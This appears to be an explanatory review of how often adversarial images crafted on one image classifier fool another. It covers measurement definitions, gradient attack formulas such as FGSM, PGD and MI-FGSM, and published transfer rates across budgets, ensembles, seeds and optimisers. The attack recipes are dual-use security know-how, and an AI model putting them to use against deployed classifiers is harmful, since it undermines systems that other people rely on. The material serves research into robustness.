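# How often adversarial images made on one classifier fool another: measured transfer rates across architectures, datasets and training methods

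## What is a transfer rate and how is it measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a picture may still plainly show a washing machine, but the network labels it as something else. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs in 2013 and reported that an image made to fool one network often fools another that was not used to make it. Researchers call this effect transfer.

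Transfer matters to security because the common methods for making adversarial examples need access to a network's parameters. An attacker who cannot inspect a company's classifier can still download or train a different one, make images that fool it, and submit them to the company. The attacker makes the images on the source model (also called the surrogate or substitute model) and tries them on the target model, or victim. An attack on the source model itself, with full knowledge of its parameters, is a white-box attack, and the share of images on which it works is the white-box success rate.

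Published transfer rates vary widely. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, put the usual range at 30–70%, but individual results for fairly similar networks are sometimes below 10% or above 90%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies allow the attacker to do and in how they count successful transfers.

### The perturbation budget

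Studies limit how much an attacker can change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace it with a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, or epsilon (ε). Most studies apply it to the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the image. A budget of 16/255 is common for larger photographs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

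The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows large changes to a few pixels if the others change very little. Since the norm grows with the number of pixels, many papers divide it by the square root of that number, which gives the root mean square change. There is no exact conversion between the two norms, but the root mean square change can never exceed the largest single change. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used a root mean square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale. An attack with a budget of 16/255 cannot distort an image that much, so the paper's transfer rates are not directly comparable with those from 16/255 attacks.

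An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer to a second network.

### How the attacks work

The attacks that recur in transfer studies all use the network's loss, J(x, y), a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y of image x. Its gradient, ∇J, gives for every pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step in that direction:

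x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so practically every value moves by the full budget. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the network's output.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step at a smaller size α. Their version, the basic iterative method, now usually goes by the name I-FGSM:

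x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) }

After each step, the Clip function brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 when ε is 16. Later studies tend to fix the number of steps T, often at 10, and set the step size α to ε/T.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop with a random start. In the software library *Torchattacks* (2020), x₀ is the image plus uniform noise between −ε and ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that clipping is then necessary, because the noise has already used part of the budget and nothing else limits the step size.

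The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along that:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum puts each step's gradient on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step; at μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) designed the method for transfer in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They argued that plain iteration fits the perturbation too closely to the source model, and that accumulating gradients makes the update direction more stable.

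All of these attacks have variants. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label. An attack with an l2 budget uses the gradient divided by its l2 norm instead of the gradient's sign. Many later attacks also use input augmentation, randomly resizing, shifting or rescaling the image at each step so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one network.

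### Datasets and networks

Nearly all the measurements use four image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. The version of ImageNet used in these measurements has 1,000 classes, with over a million photographs for training and 50,000 more for validation. Networks usually process ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

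Most of the networks are convolutional (CNNs), which means they pass small local filters over the image in successive layers. VGG networks are plain stacks of 3 by 3 filters. Inception networks, of which GoogLeNet was the first, run filters of several sizes side by side. ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and DenseNets connect every layer in a block with every other. MobileNets split each filter into parts that need less computation, so that they can run on phones. Big Transfer models (BiT) are ResNets first trained on a far larger image collection. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention, rather than filters, to relate the patches to one another. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the layer count.

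### One experiment, several rates

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, give a definition that serves well as a standard. Take two classifiers, i and j, and m images that both label correctly. Attack every image on i, and count how many of the results j mislabels:

t(i, j) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[ Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Here Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) is the adversarial version of image k made on model i, and Cⱼ gives model j's label for it. The square bracket equals 1 when that label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The formula includes images whether or not the attack fooled the source, model i.

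To compare the alternatives, suppose a study starts with 1,000 images, of which both models classify 760 correctly. The attack fools the source model on 700 of those 760. The target model misclassifies the adversarial versions of 304 of the 760, including 294 of the 700 that fooled the source. By the definition above, the transfer rate is 304 out of 760, or 40%.

Many papers count only the images on which the attack fooled the source, which gives 294 out of 700, or 42%. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls this the untargeted transfer rate. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that resist transfer, uses a stricter condition, that both models classify the clean image correctly and the adversarial one incorrectly. Over the 760 images, that gives 294, or 39%. This score therefore falls when the attack fails on the source, even if the target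 is no harder to fool.

At least one model misclassified each of the remaining 240 images before any attack. If the target misclassifies the adversarial versions of 206 of them, its total is 510 errors on 1,000 images, or 51%. Part of that figure is not due to the attack, since the target would have misclassified many of the 240 anyway. How much this inflates the rate depends on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mahmood and colleagues classify 93–99% of clean images correctly, but their ImageNet networks classify only 75–85% correctly, so a rate measured this way on ImageNet would include far more ordinary error.

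Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that all five of their networks classified correctly, but they reported the target's accuracy, so a low number in their tables means high transfer. In the invented case, the target keeps 60% accuracy on the 760 images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) dropped the images that the source misclassified and kept the failed attacks in the denominator. The name of a measure doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "fooling rate" in one place for the share of all images that the target misclassifies and in another for the share it misclassifies among examples that fooled the source.

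The choice can change a published result much more than it does here. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports both kinds of count for two Inception v3 networks, A and B, that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The images came from ImageNet and the budget was 16/255. The third attack in the table is I-FGSM aimed at the label to which network A assigns the lowest probability, and the paper counts any error by B as a transfer.

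| Attack, made on A | Error of A, all images | Error of B, all images | Error of B where the attack fooled A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| I-FGSM, least likely label | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The least-likely-label attack has a transfer rate of 32% without the filter and 13% with it. This attack fools A almost every time, so the filter removes mainly images that A misclassified before the attack. An Inception v3 misclassifies roughly 22% of clean ImageNet photographs. With FGSM, the filter also removes the many images on which the attack failed. Those images presumably seldom fool B either, so removing them raises the rate. FGSM therefore transfers one and a half times as well as the least-likely-label attack without the filter and four times as well with it.

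The transfer rate also depends on whether an error means that the true label is no longer the network's top prediction or that it is no longer among the top five. For I-FGSM from A to B, the filtered rate is 46% under the first definition and 15% under the second.

Targeted attacks need a separate score. Liu and colleagues use the matching rate, the share of adversarial examples to which the target model gives the label the attacker chose. Katzir and Elovici count a transfer as targeted when both models give the same wrong label, even if the attacker didn't choose it. Su and colleagues count a success when the chosen label is anywhere in the target model's top five, a rule that makes success easier for targeted attacks but harder for untargeted ones.

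### Reading a transfer matrix

Studies of several networks report their results in a transfer matrix, with source models as rows, target models as columns and a rate in each cell. Su and colleagues compared 18 networks, which gives 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. The order matters because the rate from i to j may differ greatly from the rate from j to i. Mahmood and colleagues identify the sources as the rows in their table's caption but as the columns in their main text. The figures quoted in the text match the caption, so a reader who followed the text's description would swap source and target in every comparison.

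Each row of the matrix shows how well images made on one source network fool the others, and each column shows how easily one target network is fooled. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) calls these transmissibility and receivability, and computes transmissibility as the Euclidean norm of a source's scores. Compared with a plain average, the norm favours a source with a few very high scores over one with even results. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) averages over all ordered pairs of networks to get one figure for the group.

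In the matrices of Su and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, the diagonal holds white-box results, where source and target are the same network, so it doesn't measure transfer. Dong and colleagues mark these cells with an asterisk. If a paper counts only images that fooled the source, these cells are 100% by construction. To measure transfer within one architecture, a researcher has to train a second copy from scratch and attack one copy with images made on the other, as Mahmood and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled their ResNet-56 every time in the white-box test, but images made on one copy fooled the other 85.9% of the time. They left the ImageNet diagonal blank because training the copies would have taken too much computation.

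An average transfer rate can also include a white-box result, which is the attack's success on the model it was made on. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks made on a ResNet-50 and reports an average success rate of 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM over 13 targets and defences. One of the 13 is the ResNet-50 itself, on which FGSM succeeds 49.2% of the time and I-FGSM 99.6%. Without that result, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, and FGSM's lead grows from 2.6 percentage points to 7.

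### Budget, attack and images

Even a carefully scored rate applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Published rates lie on a curve between two extremes. With a budget of zero, the adversarial images are the clean ones, so the rate on images that both classifiers label correctly must be zero. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a budget of 128 reduced a network's accuracy almost to zero, but people could no longer recognise the images either.

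Some researchers therefore measure success at every level of distortion instead of just one. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) reports the probability that an attack succeeds with less than a given distortion, across all distortions. Its stated aim is to separate the usefulness of the source from the robustness of the target, since a fragile target makes any source look effective. One of the measures that Gu and colleagues describe has a similar purpose. It divides the damage that a perturbation made on the source does to the target by the damage from a perturbation made on the target directly.

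The transfer rate can depend as much on the attack as on the pair of networks. Wang and colleagues used several attacks to alter the same images on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the results on a VGG-16. I-FGSM fooled the VGG-16 in 36.5% of cases, MI-FGSM in 57.9%, and a more elaborate method called reverse adversarial perturbation in 87.8%. The difference is even larger when an attack stops at the smallest change that works. *TREND* (2020) reports a ResNet18 experiment in which PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distortion, each produced about 9,085 images that fooled the source network. About 90% of the PGD images transferred, compared with under 4% of the Carlini–Wagner images, which had about an eighth of the l2 distortion.

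The number of test images limits how precisely a transfer rate can be measured. With 100 images, as in the tests by Liu and colleagues, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way; with 1,000, the margin is about three. Katzir and Elovici argue that different test images can also produce vastly different rates for the same two models, because whether an example transfers depends on where the target's decision boundary runs near that image. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses seven networks, which form 42 ordered pairs, and scores each image from 0 to 42 by counting the pairs across which its adversarial versions transfer.

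## How do the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps change the rate?

The transfer rate between two fixed networks can change severalfold with the attacker's settings, and an attack that works better on the source may work worse on the target. Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. The rates below are shares of all adversarial images, so they include any photograph the network would have mislabelled anyway.

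| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten doubles the success rate on the source model but cuts the rate on VGG-16 by a third. Single-step FGSM also has a higher success rate than iterative I-FGSM on the nine other targets and defences that Wang and colleagues tested.

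The usual explanation is overfitting, as Dong and colleagues argued when they introduced momentum. I-FGSM's later steps respond to fine details of the ResNet-50's loss that VGG-16 may not share. Steps can also cancel out when a pixel value goes up at one step and down at the next, which leaves that part of the budget unused.

Momentum reduces both problems by keeping the step direction steadier. Variance tuning goes further by stepping, in effect, along the average gradient of many slightly altered copies of the image. A direction that raises the loss for all the copies is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network.

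*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports signal-to-noise ratios for attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. These correspond to a root mean square change of roughly 10 for PGD and 15 for MI-FGSM on the 0–255 scale, so part of the advantage of MI-FGSM's momentum may come from using more of the budget. Random resizing and padding, an input augmentation method known as DI, leaves the root mean square change at about 10 but raises the transfer rate to VGG-19 from PGD's 72.7% to 99.1%. MI-FGSM reaches only 78.1% with a larger perturbation, so DI's gain must come almost entirely from a better perturbation direction.

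### Combining momentum and input augmentation

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) searched for the best combination of these techniques. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs that ten different networks all classify correctly. Each network serves in turn as the source, with the other nine as targets. Every attack has a budget of 8/255 and runs for 100 steps of 1/255.

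The strongest combination makes four random changes at each step: it adds noise to the image, drops patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the image, and shifts it. It also uses a form of momentum that moves along the previous gradient before calculating the next one. Li and colleagues report the targets' accuracy, so the transfer rate is 100% minus that figure. With ResNet-50 as the source, average target accuracy falls from 87.79% with I-FGSM to 35.70% with the combined attack, so the transfer rate rises from 12.2% to 64.3%.

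| Source | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| VGG-19 | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Inception v3 | 6.3% | 41.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.7% | 66.4% |
| ViT-B | 9.7% | 67.3% |
| Mean of all ten sources | 8.4% | 57.6% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that borrows design features from vision transformers. Both columns use the same networks, photographs, budget and number of steps, but their mean rates differ by a factor of almost seven. The best source also depends on the attack. ResNet-50 ranks first of the ten with I-FGSM but only fourth with the combined attack, behind ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B and another vision transformer, BEiT-B.

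The choice of augmentation matters more than the form of momentum, which changes the mean rate by at most 0.04 percentage points. But adding more augmentation can lower the rate. Also rescaling the pixel values lowers the mean to 56.9%, and mixing in parts of other photographs lowers it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered images then no longer resemble the source model's training images.

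### When more steps help

Ten steps are enough for some attacks and far too few for others. Zhao and colleagues plotted the transfer rate against the number of steps for attacks in several families. MI-FGSM and two related momentum attacks reached their highest rates within ten steps. Further steps brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the rate. The same happened when the target was a vision transformer or a model trained specifically to resist transfer attacks.

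The transfer rate took more steps to level off for attacks that augment the input, disrupt the source network's internal features instead of its final prediction, or modify the source network. Zhao and colleagues gave these families 50 steps and the momentum attacks ten. Earlier studies often ran every attack for the same small number of steps, which stopped the slower ones before they converged and made them look weaker than they were. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of transfer rate against steps, which would show both premature stopping and overfitting.

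Overfitting explains the difference for augmented attacks. Without randomness, extra steps mostly fit the perturbation more closely to the source classifier, but when each step uses a new random version of the image, they add information about which changes work in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because several of the slower attacks involve no randomness.

Some attacks also use more computation than their number of steps suggests, because an attack with input augmentation can average the gradients of several altered copies of the image at each step. Fifty steps with five copies each require 250 gradient calculations, while a ten-step MI-FGSM attack requires ten. When DI images made on Inception v3 were tested on a ResNet-50, 65.4% transferred with one copy per step and 76.5% with 20.

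Targeted attacks generally need more steps. Wang and colleagues allow ten for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. But extra steps don't make every method transfer well. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, targeted MI-FGSM stayed below 3% however long it ran, and it too declined after an early peak. The momentum attack that looks one step ahead eventually reached 9.4%.

### A larger budget

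The transfer rate generally rises with the budget, but the shape of the curve depends on the networks and the attack. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) measured the rate at four budgets in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, using 200 ImageNet photographs that both networks in each pair classified correctly. Their attack needs only the source's output scores. It starts with a group of altered images, repeatedly mutates and recombines the best ones, and stops when one fools the source.

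| Budget | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 28.5% | 12.5% |
| 12/255 | 61.5% | 30.0% |
| 18/255 | 81.5% | 46.5% |
| 24/255 | 90.0% | 59.0% |

The first pair's transfer rate rises 33 percentage points between budgets of 6/255 and 12/255, but less than nine points between 18/255 and 24/255, as it nears its maximum. The second pair's rate is still rising steadily at the largest budget.

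The high transfer rates at the largest budgets may have little to do with the source model. The search begins by adding random vertical stripes to the photograph. It needed a median of 211 queries to fool the ResNet-50 at 6/255 but only one at 24/255, so in most cases at the larger budget the first striped image already worked. A 90% transfer rate at that budget may mainly show that stripes of this strength disrupt VGG-16 too. Testing random stripes directly on the target would separate this effect from genuine transfer.

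Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks at both common budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. The first three rows below use a ResNet-50 as the source model. The last row is CDA, a generative attack in which a separate network, trained against a ResNet-152, produces each perturbation in a single pass.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% → 79.6% | 50.7% → 72.7% | 28.0% → 43.6% | 12.7% → 21.2% |
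| MI-FGSM | 67.2% → 85.7% | 59.9% → 78.1% | 39.4% → 55.8% | 17.3% → 31.4% |
| DI | 91.6% → 99.0% | 92.6% → 99.1% | 46.4% → 69.8% | 20.7% → 36.9% |
| CDA | 45.4% → 99.2% | 69.4% → 99.2% | 34.4% → 97.8% | 15.9% → 82.1% |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplies PGD's transfer rate by about 1.5 on each of the convolutional networks. DI's rate is already near its maximum on VGG-19 at 8/255, but it rises by 23 points on Inception v3. CDA's rate changes the most. On DenseNet-121, it is lower than PGD's at 8/255 but almost 20 points higher at 16/255. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the budget.

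The ViT-B column needs a correction before it can be compared with the others. Zhao and colleagues chose photographs that all four of their convolutional networks classified correctly, but ViT-B misclassified 5.3% of them without any attack. These errors could account for up to two-fifths of PGD's 12.7% rate against ViT-B at the smaller budget.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that fools the source. The Carlini–Wagner attack, often shortened to C&W, finds the perturbation δ that minimises

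‖δ‖₂² + c · max( Z_y − max_{k≠y} Z_k, −κ )

Z_k is the score the source gives label k before converting scores into probabilities, and y is the true label. The constant c sets the weight on fooling the source relative to keeping the perturbation small. κ is the confidence parameter. When κ is zero, the attack gains nothing by going further once a wrong label's score matches the true label's. From then on, it only shrinks the perturbation, so the image ends up almost exactly on the source's decision boundary.

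The target's boundary is rarely in the same place as the source's. An image that has barely crossed the source's boundary may not have crossed the target's, which would explain why under 4% of the Carlini–Wagner images transferred in the *TREND* experiment. The confidence parameter κ sets the margin by which the wrong label must win. With a larger κ, the image lies further past the source's boundary and is more likely to be past the target's too, but the change to the image is larger. The elastic-net attack (EAD) uses the same parameter and adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixel values. A transfer rate for either attack therefore means little unless the study also gives κ and the resulting distortion.

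### Measuring the distortion instead

One way to avoid choosing a budget is to measure how far an image must move before the target misclassifies it. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* keeps only the direction of the perturbation made on the source, then scales the perturbation until it is just large enough to fool the target, so the attack's original budget makes almost no difference. The paper measures distance as the root mean square change to the image.

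The paper compares this distance with two others on the same target. One comes from white-box attacks. The other comes from black-box attacks that can see only the target's predicted label and may submit 2,000 queries. If d̄ is the mean distance over all the images, the score for source s and target t is

T(s, t) = ( d̄(black-box) − d̄(transfer) ) / ( d̄(black-box) − d̄(white-box) )

A score of 1 means that transfer needs no more distortion than a white-box attack, and 0 means that it needs as much as a black-box attack. For example, if the mean distances were 1 for white-box, 9 for black-box and 5 for transfer, the score would be 0.5. The score is negative when transfer needs more distortion than the black-box attack.

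Negative scores were common. The tests covered 48 ImageNet networks and 100 photographs, and excluded sources with the same type of architecture as the target. DI scored 0.52 with the best source but −0.16 with a random one. In one example, a photograph needed a change of 5.6 with the best source, 35.9 with a random source and 87.8 with the worst, and the largest change destroyed the image. An ordinary transfer rate measures only whether each perturbation works within the budget.

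The score doesn't describe an attacker who gets only one attempt, because finding the right length takes a few queries to the target. A negative score can also mislead, because the black-box attack it refers to uses thousands of queries, and an attacker limited to fewer might still prefer transfer. Since the score uses mean distances, a few photographs that need very large changes can lower it sharply.

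Still, this method can show whether attacks that seek the smallest change transfer badly because they stop too soon or because they move in the wrong direction. With the best choice of source, I-FGSM and PGD both score 0.29. BP, a small-perturbation attack, scores 0.27, so its direction is almost as good as theirs once the length is right. DeepFool, another small-perturbation attack, scores only 0.03, so its direction is evidently worse. Stopping at the boundary can therefore explain most of BP's poor transfer, but not DeepFool's. The paper didn't test Carlini–Wagner or EAD this way.

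### Attacking several sources at once

An attacker can also make the perturbation on several source models at once, usually by averaging their losses or their output scores. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the details of any one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, compared four source models with 20. They used 1,000 photographs that every network classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten attack steps. The eight targets were two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defended models.

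MI-FGSM succeeded 72.6% of the time on average with four sources and 93.2% with 20. Its rate on ViT-B rose from 54.7% to 85.5%, although all the sources were convolutional. Attacks that already transferred well gained less. DI, for example, rose from 86.5% to 96.8%. Success rates also leveled off as the number of sources approached 20.

Using 20 sources takes five times as much computation and memory as using four. Yang and colleagues got much of the benefit without the extra computation and memory by drawing four networks at random from the 20 at each step. With this method, MI-FGSM reached 88.4%.

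Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, extended the measurement to 64 sources. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2016.) They made targeted attacks on 100 photographs, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps, and tested them on seven other networks. The success rate roughly followed

rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of sources, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points: going from 32 sources to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The typical error of the fitted curve is five or six points. With few sources, the result also varied widely according to which ones were chosen. The formula must eventually fail, since no rate can exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that ceiling so quickly that Liu and colleagues reduced the budget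 to 2/255 to see the trend.

These results came from an attack designed to find directions common to the source models. MI-FGSM gained less in the same targeted tests. As the number of source models grew, their gradients increasingly cancelled one another, leaving little for the attack to follow. Yang and colleagues still measured large gains with MI-FGSM, but their attacks were untargeted and had twice the perturbation budget.

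The choice of source models can matter more than their number. In *How to choose your best allies*, DI scored 0.43 on average with three randomly chosen sources and 0.72 with the best three. Against one small vision transformer, three well-chosen sources scored 0.56, while 20 random ones scored 0.47.

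## How often do examples transfer when only the random seed or the training data differs?

Two networks with the same architecture can learn different parameters if they train on different images or use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the initial weights and, usually, the order of the training examples. Between networks that differ only in their seed, transfer rates range from under 2% to 98%, even though such networks are as similar as an attacker could reasonably hope for. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attack used.

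### Separate halves of MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks without convolutions. Two had the same layer widths but learned from different halves. The third was wider and learned from the first half. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make the network misclassify it. The root mean square change was about 0.06, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. They then enlarged each perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction.

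| Source → target | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, half 1 → wide, half 1 | 26.2% | 98% |
| Wide, half 1 → narrow, half 1 | 6.25% | 96% |
| Narrow, half 1 → narrow, half 2 | 5.9% | 43% |
| Narrow, half 2 → narrow, half 1 | 8.2% | 27% |
| Wide, half 1 → narrow, half 2 | 5.1% | 22% |
| Narrow, half 2 → wide, half 1 | 8.2% | 50% |

The rates include ordinary errors, since each network misclassified about 2% of the clean test images. With the smallest perturbations, the rates in most rows are little higher than that, so the effect of the training data is hard to see. It is obvious with larger perturbations. Examples then transferred almost every time between networks trained on the same half of the data, and between a fifth and a half of the time otherwise. Random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%, so nearly all of these errors were due to the direction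 of the perturbation.

No pair in the experiment differs only in its seed, because the two networks trained on the same half of the data had different widths. But width seems to have mattered little. Among pairs trained on different halves, the enlarged examples transferred 35% of the time on average when the widths matched and 36% when they didn't. Most of the fall from 97% must therefore come from the difference in training data, at least for these three networks.

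### Five learning methods

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the test with more subsets and with classifiers other than neural networks. They used five learning methods:

- a convolutional neural network;
- logistic regression, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixel values;
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between classes;
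- a decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds to single pixels;
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images.

They split the MNIST training set into five separate subsets of 10,000 images and trained five kinds of model on each, for a total of 25 models. They then altered the 10,000 test images to attack each model, tuning the attacks until nearly all the altered images fooled it. For FGSM, this meant changing pixels by up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or about 77/255. The transfer rate is the share of these images that another model of the same kind misclassified.

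Logistic regression had the highest rates, above 94% for every pair. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. Examples transferred less often with the other three methods. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the SVM's wide margins and to the lack of a gradient in trees and nearest neighbours. Logistic regression's rates are probably so high because it has no hidden layers, so two fair samples of the same digits lead to almost the same weights.

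The lowest transfer rate between neural networks, 49%, is far above the 5–8% that Szegedy and colleagues found for minimal changes between networks trained on separate halves of the data, even though each network had only a third as many training images as theirs. The attack is the most likely reason, because changing each pixel by up to 0.3 moves an image well past the source network's decision boundary.

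To measure transfer between methods, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The decision tree was the easiest target, with rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Even the highest rate against the neural network was below the lowest rate in the earlier test between separately trained neural networks, though the FGSM budget was also slightly lower this time, at 0.25. A vote among all five models gave limited protection, since logistic regression examples still fooled it 44.14% of the time.

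The rows of this matrix are not quite comparable. Papernot and colleagues matched the total change to the image across most of the attacks, at an average of 11.5%, but they couldn't adjust the attack on the decision tree, which changed the image by only 1.05%. Transfer rates from the tree to other methods may be low only because these changes were too small.

### Different seeds

*TREND* tests the effect of the seed more cleanly. It trained ten copies of each network on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random starting weights. Each copy served as the source for the other nine, giving 90 ordered pairs per network. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. Transfer rates were calculated only over images that both copies classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the source.

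Between copies of ResNet-18 trained from different seeds, an average of 8,166 images transferred, or about 90%. The standard deviation over the 90 pairs was only 104 images, or 1.1 percentage points. *TREND* concludes that initialisation has no significant effect on transfer. The rate is indeed much the same from one pair of seeds to another, but about 900 images that fooled one copy still failed on the next. With VGG-11, a plainer and older network, the rate between copies was 58.6%, so about two in five examples failed when the seed changed.

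In other measurements, transfer between retrained copies also varies with the network and the dataset. Mahmood and colleagues measured 85.9% transfer between two ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10, close to the ResNet-18 result. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that only 46% of I-FGSM examples transferred between two Inception v3 copies on ImageNet, even with twice the perturbation budget.

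Networks with the same architecture can also be trained so that few adversarial examples transfer between them. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained sets of ResNet-18 networks together on CIFAR-10, adding a penalty whenever a perturbation that raised one network's loss also raised another's. In a set of three, PGD examples made on one network with a budget of about 8/255 left the other networks 95.8% accurate on average. The networks kept their normal accuracy of about 94% on clean images, so they had learned the same task from the same data but had largely separate weaknesses. In a set of eight, accuracy under attack was 89.9%.

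Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments also cast doubt on the common practice of judging how likely examples are to transfer by the angle between two networks' gradients. Three networks trained only to have gradients that point in different directions were just 21% accurate under a shorter PGD attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the loss is too curved for the angle to determine transfer, because two perpendicular directions can both raise the loss.

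### Different optimisers

*TREND* also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to all the weights, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The table gives the PGD rates on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation, in the last row, rescales the signals between layers.

| Network | SGD → SGD | Adam → Adam | SGD → Adam | Adam → SGD |
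|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| VGG-11 | 58.6% | 51.8% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 83.0% | 49.1% | 62.1% | 50.4% |

The choice of optimiser changes the transfer rate between copies of one network by up to 34 points, far more than the choice of seeds does. Neither optimiser is safer in general, since Adam raises the rate between copies of ResNet-18 but lowers it for both versions of VGG-11.

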